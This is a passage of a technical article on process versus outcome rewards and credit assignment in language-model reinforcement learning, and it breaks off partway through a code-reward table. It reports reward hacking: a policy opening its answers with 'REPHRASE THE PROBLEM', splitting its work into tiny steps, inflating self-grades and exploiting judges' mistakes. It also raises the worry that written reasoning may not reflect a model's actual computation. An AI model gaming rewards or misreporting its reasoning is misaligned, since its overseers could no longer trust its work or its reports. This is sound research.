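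On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, however, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on final answers as well. Their step judge picked one of many solutions to each problem, and its pick was correct for 78 percent of a representative set of test problems. They released 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had, and made the labelling more efficient by choosing which solutions to send to annotators.

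Harder problems and more labels could each explain the difference. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they built their step judge by adjusting the outcome-trained one, so the similar performance of the two is unsurprising. Lightman and colleagues used the judge to select solutions and did not train the policy on its scores.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step judges

DeepSeek tried step judges in training while developing its R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among the unsuccessful attempts. The paper gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a trained judge is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the model being trained takes computing power and complicates the process.

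DeepSeek did find step judges useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. The company adds that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work. The reward hacking argument also applied to trained judges of outcomes, and DeepSeek was able to avoid both kinds for reasoning tasks because simple programs could check the results.

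Some later work keeps the step scores but replaces the trained judge with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against them. This method needs no step labels. The program can catch a malformed step, but it may accept a step in a useless direction. According to the paper, it is also often unclear whether a single action is correct for AI agents, which act over many steps, so trainers have to estimate this from the attempt's final outcome.

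### Can outcomes alone identify the good steps?

Step labels might help only by saving the learner from working out which steps led to success. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how many more attempts a learner needs without step labels. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the outcome score is the sum of these rewards. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it sees only each attempt's total, but it can still estimate the step rewards by looking for values whose sums match the totals.

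A learner can rate one step too high and the next too low, get the total right, and still rank the alternatives correctly. Suppose an attempt consists of first step A or B and then second step C or D, and the learner has seen all four combinations. If it overrates A by 0.3, it must underrate both C and D by 0.3 to match the totals for A. To match the totals for B, it must then overrate B by 0.3 too. Both first steps are now 0.3 too high, so the learner still ranks them correctly.

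Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this for attempts of any length. Let H be the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts and C a measure of how well those attempts cover what a new policy would do. Leaving aside a factor for the number of reward rules under consideration, the error in predicting the new policy's average score is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C ÷ N)

To keep this bound constant, N has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts if C stays the same. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the exponential growth that earlier analyses suggested. Jia and colleagues conclude that any large advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the training algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information.

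The result depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded attempts did. In the example, it mattered that step C could follow either A or B. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so text that begins with A never leads to the same state as text that begins with B. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of single tokens, covering the steps essentially means covering whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder.

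Emadi avoids this by grouping texts that express the same content, such as two ways of writing that x equals 5, but finds another obstacle. Good and bad early steps can lead to similar later states, so each further step weakens the evidence about which early steps were good. In a manufacturing example, each stage keeps 85 percent of the signal from the stage before. With 10,000 test items and a given signal strength at the start, final results can reveal the quality of a stage up to about 47 stages back. If each stage keeps 90 percent, the limit is about 72. A 50-stage process would therefore need an intermediate check at 85 percent but not at 90, and the rate for a language model's reasoning is hard to know in advance.

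According to Emadi, more attempts at the same problem help only a little because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most 10 independent ones. Intermediate checks help more, and evenly spaced checks work best if every step blurs the signal equally.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that gather their own attempts during training. Outcome rewards are again enough under suitable coverage conditions, but the paper also constructs a two-step task where they are not. On that task, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the learner gets only outcome rewards, but only with the square of that number if it gets step rewards.

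The comparison so far is between two ways of reporting the same reward. If an overseer also wants the reasoning to be sound, the outcome score may not measure that. In the mask problem, the incorrect step "2 days in a day" gets the same reward as the correct step, and more attempts don't change that.

### Graded proofs and judges that explain themselves

A proof often has no final answer for a program to compare with a key, so in November 2025 DeepSeek returned to trained judges. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader trained to read a whole proof, list its faults and give it one of three marks: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. Researchers call a written marking scheme like this a *rubric* and a reward based on it a *rubric reward*.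 The 0.5 mark gives partial credit for sound work that falls short, but a reasonable approach that stops well before the end still gets 0.

Mathematicians first marked a sample of proofs, and the grader earned more reward the closer its marks came to theirs. The grader could still earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark and inventing the faults, so Shao and colleagues trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. With this check in the reward, the second judge's average score for the quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks remained as accurate as before.

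The policy then learned to write proofs and to grade its own work. When asked to do both without this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even if the grader easily found errors. Shao and colleagues set its reward to

reward = 0.76 × grader's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned mark × quality of the self-assessment

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the two marks. The table shows some rewards for a self-assessment that otherwise gets full marks for quality.

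| Grader's mark | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy still receives some reward for a failed proof if its self-assessment reports the fatal error. If the grader gives every proof in a group a 0, only the self-assessments make their rewards differ, so the group-relative update reinforces the attempts that report their errors.

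Labelling also came to need less human work. For each new proof, the grader wrote many analyses and the second judge checked the faults they listed. A proof got a low mark if the second judge confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that mark, and a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

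The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The results also relied on extensive search. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a trained grader can support very strong mathematics, but not how much the mark of 0.5 contributed.

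Early step judges produced only a number for each step, whereas newer *generative* judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a generative judge for systems that look up documents while they reason. The judge checks whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a judge to give a verdict on each step of a biological protocol, name the type of error, and separately judge the whole protocol.

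It is less certain how well such judges work on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests in which the step judges then available usually failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than language models simply prompted to criticize a solution step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) says that both older and generative judges speed up learning, but warns against using their scores as the main reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

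### Methods that people endorse

Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for process supervision. If people reward only the steps they understand and approve of, training favours methods made up of such steps, whereas an outcome reward favours any method that produces the rewarded result. In mathematics that method is usually sound reasoning, but an assistant rewarded for reported user satisfaction might learn to manipulate its users. A judge who looked at each action could refuse to reward the manipulation, but only if they recognized it.

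This protection requires a judge who knows how the task should be done. In Uesato and colleagues' example of designing a computer chip's layout, an outcome reward needs only measurements such as power consumption and area, while a process reward needs detailed expert knowledge of chip design. A process reward may also exclude good methods that the experts don't recognize, which was DeepSeek's concern when it left its model's reasoning unconstrained.

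Another limit is that the judge sees only what the model writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that a language model may do most of its reasoning in its internal computations, and that its written steps may not reflect that reasoning, especially where the model could have an incentive to deceive.

An overseer doesn't always need to know how a model reached its answer. A mathematician can check a written proof without knowing how the model found it, because the proof contains everything needed to check it. But if a model recommends rejecting a loan application and lists acceptable reasons, the overseer needs to know whether those reasons produced the recommendation. A process reward for the written reasons can make them more convincing without changing how the model decides.

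## How can progress in an unfinished solution be measured?

A trainer can measure progress in an unfinished solution by how often the policy succeeds when it continues from that point. If the policy finishes the same partial attempt 20 times and reaches the right answer 14 times, its estimated chance of success from that point is 0.7. The trainer only has to check the final results and doesn't need to know how the task should be done, as a judge checking each step would.

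Researchers call this chance the *value* of the state for that policy. Language models make it easy to measure, because the trainer can return to any state by feeding the partial text back in, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The value already averages over everything the policy might do next, so a step's *advantage*, its edge over the policy's average choice, is the same as its progress:

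advantage of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Take a hypothetical failed attempt at an algebra problem:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a method that works | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Set up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Make a sign error | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Give a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The chance of success stays above 0 after the sign error because the policy sometimes corrects the mistake. If the trainer credits each step with its progress, the first two steps become more likely and the last two less likely, even though the attempt failed. An outcome reward with the group-relative update would give all four steps the same penalty, or no signal if the other attempts failed too.

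### The cost of counting

A few continuations give only a rough estimate. *ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error for a training method that measures progress this way. With a reward of 0 or 1 and M continuations from each state, the mean squared error of the estimated progress is at most 1 ÷ (2M). The typical error can be as large as 0.25 with 8 continuations and 0.16 with 20. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.05 takes 200 continuations from each state.

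*ForkGRPO* deals with the noise by shrinking measured differences, especially small ones. With 8 continuations per state, a measured gain of 0.3 counts as about 0.18, and a gain of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. The method also saves computation by branching where the model is uncertain what to write next, and by training on the continuations as well as using them to measure progress. Jia, Zhou and colleagues tested it on language models that generate text by filling in masked words. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 0.75 percentage points higher than with the most comparable method, which gives every part of an attempt the same credit.

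*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes an earlier method, VinePPO, that also runs continuations during training. VinePPO reportedly outperformed the baselines it was compared with on GSM8K and MATH, but longer attempts require more continuations. The survey adds that a model restarted from partial text may behave somewhat differently than it would have without the interruption, so the estimate holds only for that way of continuing.

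Other methods replace the counting with a prediction. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict values after seeing other attempts at the same problem and their scores. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instructs an existing model on what counts as a useful move and has it give one probability for each step. Scoring a 50-step attempt takes a few seconds. The paper adds this credit after the group-relative formula has divided by the standard deviation, so the size of the credit matters even if every attempt in the group failed.

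### Why reward the change and not the level?

A trainer with these estimates could reward a step for the chance of success it leads to, or for how much it changed that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding the change. They begin with a search that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best few. Suppose the search holds two partial solutions, with chances of success of 0.60 and 0.30, tries three next steps from each, and can keep two of the six results.

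| Starting chance | Chance after the step | Progress | Chance plus half the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A search that ranks the results by their chance of success keeps the ones with chances of 0.70 and 0.55, which means keeping a step that made things worse while dropping the one that helped most. If half the progress is added to each score, the search instead keeps the 0.70 result and the 0.50 result that came from the weaker start. That weight worked well for two of the three models tested.

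If only one partial solution can be chosen, 0.55 is still better than 0.50. The reason to keep the 0.50 solution is that the search then follows two different lines, one of which has just improved, instead of two versions of the same line. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears if the search has room to keep every partial solution. They also found that the combined score predicted the final outcome better than the estimated chance alone, especially early in a solution.

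In training, rewarding the level can do more damage. Suppose that a strong model finishes the solutions and succeeds 90 percent of the time when given only the question. If a policy merely restates the question, the chance of success stays at 0.9, so a reward for the level gives the policy 0.9 for no progress, while a reward for the change gives it 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level, their policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and did not learn the better strategy of solving the problem. They saw similar results in several training runs.

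In theory, the two rewards should work equally well if the policy compares every possible step from the same state, because the level adds the same amount to each step's reward. In practice, a policy tries only a few steps, so it can come to favor a useless step with a large reward before trying the alternatives.

### Who should finish the solution?

Setlur and colleagues call the policy that finishes the partial solutions the *prover*. The obvious choice is the policy in training, but they show that its own progress adds nothing to an outcome reward on average. Their training method credits a step with

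chance of success after the step + α × the prover's progress

where the first term is the policy's own chance, which outcome training already reinforces, and α sets the weight of the prover. Let Q be the policy's chance after the step and V its chance before. If the policy is its own prover, the credit is

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

The term αV is the same for every step the policy could take from that state, so it doesn't affect how those steps compare. The factor 1 + α only makes the updates larger. The policy therefore moves in the same direction as under the outcome reward alone.

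This result concerns the average update. A real update uses a small sample of attempts, and measuring the policy's own progress can make the update less noisy. This would explain why VinePPO and *ForkGRPO* improve on their baselines without a separate prover. But if the policy almost never succeeds, its chance of success is close to 0 before and after nearly every step, so there is little progress to measure.

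A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a bad step, so it also measures almost no progress. A convenient way to vary the prover's strength is to give the policy K tries at finishing and count a success if any of them works. If one try succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The following table applies the formula to a step that raises the policy's own chance from 0.05 to 0.15.

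| Tries allowed | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | +0.29 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.73 | +0.39 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | +0.04 |

The steps that help a good prover must also generally help the policy. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a small update in an idealized setting, the policy's improvement is at least proportional to the sum of two quantities. One is the variance of the prover's progress across the steps the policy might take, which is large if the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other is the average product of the prover's progress and the policy's progress, which is negative if the two tend to have opposite signs. Neither quantity requires the prover to be better than the policy, so a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

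The researchers tested this on a toy task in which the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers somewhere in its output. With a prover of intermediate strength, the policy learned the task perfectly in fewer than 1,000 training iterations, while outcome reward alone needed more than 10,000. Weaker and stronger provers didn't help. In this task the researchers could calculate progress almost exactly, which trainers usually can't do.

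### How much provers helped

For real mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues trained models called *process advantage verifiers* to predict the prover's progress, so they didn't have to run continuations during reinforcement learning. To make the training data, they cut solutions at different points and had the policy finish each partial solution about 20 times. They collected more than 300,000 labelled partial solutions for each policy, or about 6 million continuations at that rate.

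The policies were Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the problems came from MATH. Adding the verifiers' scores to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome reward alone, compared with the 1 to 2 percent gain that Setlur and colleagues report for earlier step judges trained from automatic labels. The smaller model also reached the outcome-trained model's accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations, not counting the work of labelling the verifiers' data.

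The benefit extended to hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With only 16 or 32 attempts, the policy trained on progress solved substantially more of these than the outcome-trained policy did. Outcome training also seemed to narrow the range of solutions the model tried. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model was less likely to find a correct answer after outcome training than before reinforcement learning. The progress-trained policy did not show this decline, probably because it had also been rewarded for good steps in failed attempts.

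Weak provers did well in these experiments. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both policies, although both soon outperformed it at the task. When the researchers instead used verifiers to guide a search, a 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size.

### Why this credit can change the goal

The prover's progress looks like a potential-based bonus whose potential is the prover's chance of success. But standard reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it, so later bonuses cancel earlier ones. In the algebra example, the bonuses from the first step onward add up to −0.2 whichever step the policy took.

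Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the step that chooses the right method keeps its +0.3 despite the later sign error. This makes their approach useful for failed attempts, but it also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Training can favor steps that make the policy less likely to succeed if the prover has skills the policy lacks. In a hypothetical geometry problem, the prover is good at calculus and the policy isn't. Turning the problem into an integral raises the prover's chance of solving it from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers the policy's from 0.2 to 0.1. An elementary step would raise the policy's chance to 0.4 and leave the prover's unchanged. If α, the weight on the change in the prover's chance, is 5, the value that worked best for the smaller Gemma model in reinforcement learning, the integral gets a reward of 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.6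 and the elementary step gets 0.4. Training therefore pushes the policy toward integrals it usually can't solve. That may help if the policy later learns calculus, but the training signal doesn't indicate whether it will.

### Rewarding the correct beginning

Three methods published in 2026 measure progress without a separate prover. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces verifiable prefix policy optimization (VPPO), which uses a trained judge only to find the first error in a failed attempt. VPPO then rewards the policy for the text before the error and penalizes it for the rest.

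In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88 percent contained at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct beginning made up 34 percent of the steps. In another test, a model made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. Each failed attempt was cut at the first error, and the model continued from the correct beginning. It solved eight problems this way that it had failed in all 32 original attempts. But it made 32 continuations from each beginning, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may be due to the additional tries.

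VPPO gives a correct attempt a score of 1, the beginning of a failed attempt 0.5, and the rest of the failed attempt 0, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the rewarded beginning is a third of each, the average is about 0.17, so the beginnings get +0.33 and the remainders get −0.17. An outcome reward would give no signal in this case. If six of the eight attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.79 and the beginnings of the two failures get −0.29. For a more capable model, Liu and colleagues found that replacing such negative values with 0 worked better.

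The method led to reward hacking. The policy learned to split its work into many small steps, which put more text before the first error and so earned more reward. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by not rewarding the last part of the text before that error.

Training with VPPO instead of outcome reward raised three models' average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 33.7 to 35.4 percent, from 36.6 to 38.0 percent and from 42.9 to 44.8 percent. Two other methods, which turn step judgments into a single score for the whole attempt, did worse than outcome reward in five of six comparisons. Step judgments helped reliably only when the trainer used them to treat the parts of an attempt differently.

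### Matching intermediate results

A correct step doesn't always bring the solution closer. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) measure progress by comparing the policy's work with a known solution. They list the solution's intermediate results, such as a lemma or the value of an unknown, and reward each segment of an attempt for the number of new results it reaches. The policy can reach them by any route. If it reaches a later result directly, it also gets credit for the earlier ones it no longer needs, and a correct final answer earns full credit.

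No failed attempt can therefore score higher than a success. If some policy can solve the problem every time, the best policies are the same as under an outcome reward. Otherwise, the ranking of policies can change because failed attempts keep their credit, as it can with partial credit for near misses. Fu and colleagues note this difference from potential-based shaping.

They tested it on synthetic word problems that require reasoning chains of different lengths. The table gives success rates after the same amount of training.

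| Training reward | Chain of 8 | Chain of 16 | Chain of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Results reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Results reached, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome reward worked well on short chains and barely at all on long ones. Fu and colleagues explain this with a calculation in which the policy reaches each of n results with probability p once it has the prerequisites. Under outcome reward, the training signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to p^(n/2). If p is 0.8, going from 20 results to 40 reduces the ratio about ninefold. With segment-by-segment credit, the ratio falls no faster than 1 ÷ log n under suitable conditions. The table also suggests that reaching useful results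 is a better measure of progress than logical consistency, since a consistent argument can fail to bring the solution any closer.

The gains were less even on real mathematics. After training on hard problems, the policy solved 45.9 percent of held-out problems, compared with 44.1 percent under outcome reward. It scored higher than the outcome-trained policy on one outside competition (37.9 against 35.4 percent) and lower on another (53.5 against 56.0 percent).

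Another experiment used problems that the starting model had never solved in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens. Point matching gave the best overall results of the methods tested. The policy trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens did better than the one trained with 8,000 when both were later allowed 16,000. The policy trained with 8,000 tended to guess an answer and stop early. Fu and colleagues suspect that it learned to finish within the limit, whereas the policy trained with 4,000 could not finish and earned rewards only for intermediate results.

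### Paying the policy to start again

Sometimes it is most useful to abandon an unpromising attempt. In the algebra example, the policy's chance of success was 0.2 at the start and 0.1 after the sign error, so starting again would double it. Outcome training doesn't encourage this, because a guess might be rewarded and giving up never is. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes this by rewarding the policy for restarting.

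They make eight attempts at a problem, cut each at a random point, and have the policy continue eight times from each cut. A continuation can give an answer, which earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or restart, which earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch:

reward for restarting = c × (1 − r^R) ÷ (1 − r)

Here c is the share of continuations from the other seven cuts that end in a correct answer, r is the share that restart, and R is the number of restarts allowed (5). If c is 0.3 and r is 0.2, a restart earns about 0.375. The policy then does best to continue if its chance of success is higher than that and to restart if it is lower.

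Wang and colleagues also found that failures usually start early. They cut off wrong solutions at different points, had the model continue from there, and compared the accuracy of these continuations with that of fresh attempts. For most wrong solutions, accuracy had already dropped considerably when the model continued from only the first 20 percent. This raises a concern about VPPO, which rewards the beginning of a failed attempt as long as the judge finds no error in it. An error-free beginning can still leave the model less likely to succeed than if it started over, and in that case VPPO reinforces a step that made negative progress.

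With the same training budget, *Re²* beat DAPO, an outcome-based method, by an average of 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points on five benchmarks, depending on the model. Restarts rose from 0.5 percent of responses to more than 30 percent. Part of the gain comes from extra computation during testing, because the model could restart until it gave an answer. When Wang and colleagues counted restarts as attempts and took a majority vote, *Re²* could do worse than DAPO with few attempts but did better with more than 64.

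The *Re²* policy benefited most on problems it could solve but not reliably. On one group of problems, accuracy was 51.2 percent with DAPO and 81.7 percent with *Re²*. On problems the starting model had never solved, neither method taught the model to find the answer, and the *Re²* policy almost always restarted.

### Problems nobody has solved

Continuation counts become less informative as success becomes rare. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, a trainer who runs 20 continuations will see no success about 98 percent of the time and record a value of 0. A step that doubles or halves that chance will usually get a 0 too. Allowing the prover K tries doesn't help if the trainer calculates its chance of success from that estimate, because 1 − (1 − 0)^K is still 0. A stronger prover would help, but there may not be one for a problem at the limit of what any system can do.

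*Re²* has the same weakness. If no continuation succeeds, a restart earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, and the policy gets no signal. Point matching can reward progress even when no attempt succeeds, but it takes its intermediate results from an existing solution. Fu and colleagues used solutions written by a stronger model, so even the problems that were nearly impossible for the policy had already been solved. For an open problem, an overseer could list results that seem likely to be needed, but if the list is wrong, the policy earns credit for following a dead end.

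VPPO needs only a judge that can find the first error, so it works without a successful attempt or a reference solution. Liu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, each already labeled with the location of its first error. The judge identified the right step 63.2 percent of the time. It placed the error too late 7.3 percent of the time, which means rewarding a mistake. On a problem nobody has solved, the trainer may have no such labels to test the judge against. Even a judge that finds every error can't tell from correctness alone whether the steps lead toward a solution.

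## When does partial credit slow learning down?

Partial credit can slow learning even when the judge scores every attempt accurately. The risk is greatest when the policy produces near misses much more often than successes, as it usually does on hard tasks. Training can then raise the probability of near misses faster than that of successes, even though successes receive higher rewards. Shang and colleagues work out how this happens and show that scoring a fairly good output as if it were worthless can sometimes speed up learning.

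### Why common near misses pull ahead

A language model gives each possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, training on one output leaves the scores of the others alone, and each score grows at the rate

growth of score = probability × advantage

An output's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the best output has probability 0.01 and reward 1, a mediocre one has probability 0.30 and reward 0.8, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is then −0.44.

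| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.014 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |

The mediocre output's score grows about 26 times as fast as the best output's. As the policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre output, the average reward climbs toward 0.8 and the best output's advantage shrinks toward 0.2. By then the policy rarely produces the best output, so it has little chance to learn from it.

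Now suppose the trainer gives the mediocre output −1 as well. The average reward drops to −0.98. The best output's score grows at 0.020 and the mediocre output's score falls, so the best output leads from the start.

Reducing the credit helps only if it becomes very small. If failures get a reward of 0 and successes get 1, with the same probabilities as before, any credit above about 0.06 makes the mediocre output's score grow faster than the best output's.

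### What the theorem covers

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, p, shrinks. The time to reach a near-best average reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) if the mediocre output gets its true reward, but at most proportional to 1/p if it gets the lowest reward instead.

The proof assumes a single task with a finite set of outputs: one best, one mediocre, and the rest equally bad. It also assumes very small training steps, updates computed from exact averages instead of samples, and outputs that share no features. The starting policy must already strongly favor the mediocre output. For the rewards in the example, the best output's starting probability must be below about 1 in a million and the mediocre one's above 92 percent.

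The bounds are also loose. For a target average reward of 0.9, they guarantee a delay only if p is below roughly 10^(−78). The theorem shows that the effect exists, but the simulations are more informative about when it matters. The best output started with a probability of 5, 10 or 15 percent in the simulations, and the mediocre one with 50 percent. The policy still concentrated on the mediocre output first, and it stalled for longer when the best output started with a lower probability.

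Partial credit can slow learning even when scores vary widely at the start. Crediting the mediocre output gives the initial scores a higher variance than giving it no credit, but the variance collapses once nearly every output is mediocre.

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to predict which trained judges would produce the best language models. They measured each judge's accuracy but ignored ranking mistakes among outputs that score below the policy's average, since such outputs generally don't gain probability. Across 13 judges and four language models, this measure usually predicted the trained models' performance better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the theory explains only part of what happens in real training.

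### When a near miss resembles a success

In a real language model, training on one output also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues represent each output by a list of numbers, its *features*, and measure how far the features of two outputs point in the same direction. The growth of the best output's score then gains a second term:

mediocre output's probability × its advantage × similarity to the best output

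Suppose the similarity is 0.5, on a scale where each output has a similarity of 1 to itself. In the example above, the best output's score then grows at a rate of 0.014 + 0.5 × 0.372 = 0.200, about 14 times as fast as before. If the similarity is −0.5, the score falls at a rate of 0.172.

When the best and mediocre outputs have negative similarity, the delay gets longer, and from some starting points the policy never does better than the mediocre output. The policy can avoid stalling if the similarity is positive, which Shang and colleagues prove for cases where the best output has the mediocre one's features to a greater degree. If the two are similar enough, partial credit can be necessary, because every penalty for the mediocre output also makes the best one less likely.

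The methodical search in the earlier building example is a near miss of this helpful kind, because successful searches use the same method.

### Half credit for following half the instructions

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They added the same two writing instructions to 4,000 ordinary requests and trained the model with 96 attempts per request. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

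One pair of instructions told the model to start with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. At first, the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With half credit it learned only the easier one, but with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. Another pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and for each word on a new line. The model was about equally likely to follow either of these at first, and both rewards worked well. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

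Suppose that in a group of 96 attempts, one follows both instructions, 30 follow only the easy one and 65 follow neither. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the one success gets an advantage of about 9.7 and every other attempt gets a small penalty. With half credit for following only the easy instruction, the success's advantage falls to 3.4 and each of the 30 partial successes gets 1.4, so together the partial successes have about 12 times as much weight in the update as the success.

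On the difficult pair, though, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both instructions in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, depending on how often full successes occurred. If following one instruction counts half as much as following both, the average result is about the same as with half credit.

Unequal starting probabilities don't always slow learning either. Shang and colleagues report two more pairs in which one instruction was much easier at first, yet the model quickly learned both with half credit. In one pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. In the other, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward worked for one of these pairs and failed for the other. Such failures were common when the model almost never followed both instructions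 at the start.

Half credit stalled in one pair that included the instruction to start with a verb and worked in another, so the outcome depends on the combination of instructions. The researchers chose the pairs to illustrate different behaviors, so the results don't show how common each behavior is.

### Programs that pass some of their tests

In programming, a trainer can easily give partial credit based on the share of tests a program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewarding only programs that pass every test. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved after training, with one attempt and with 16.

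| Model and update rule | All tests, 1 attempt | Share of tests, 1 attempt | All tests, 16 attempts | Share of tests, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, group-relative | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, group-relative | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

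Models trained on partial credit learned faster at first in the first of these experiments, but their lead disappeared. With 16 attempts, they did slightly worse in every comparison. The early lead was also smaller under the leave-one-out rule, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that this division amplifies partial credit when full successes are scarce.

In one experiment, researchers looked at 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed. For each problem, they made one small update based on partial credit and measured whether it raised the probability of a known correct solution. The probability barely rose. The updates from individual attempts often pushed in opposite directions and largely canceled out.

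One problem required programs to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a more promising method but failed every test because of a logical error. Partial credit reinforced the brute-force program and penalized the more promising one.

Li and colleagues used an AI judge to estimate how common such cases were. It labeled a failed program helpful if small fixes could turn it into the reference solution, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, ran too slowly or was fitted to the tests. In 57.4 percent of the 392 groups, partial credit reinforced at least one harmful program while penalizing a helpful one. This may overstate the problem, because a different algorithm can also be correct. The probability test would similarly miss progress toward a solution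 unlike the reference.

### A ladder of failures

Trainers can also reward a program for how far it gets before it fails. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used such a ladder to train a language model to write fast programs:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the output | −0.05 |
| The program does not compile | 0 |
| The program crashes | 0.05 |
| The program runs but gives a wrong result | 0.10 |
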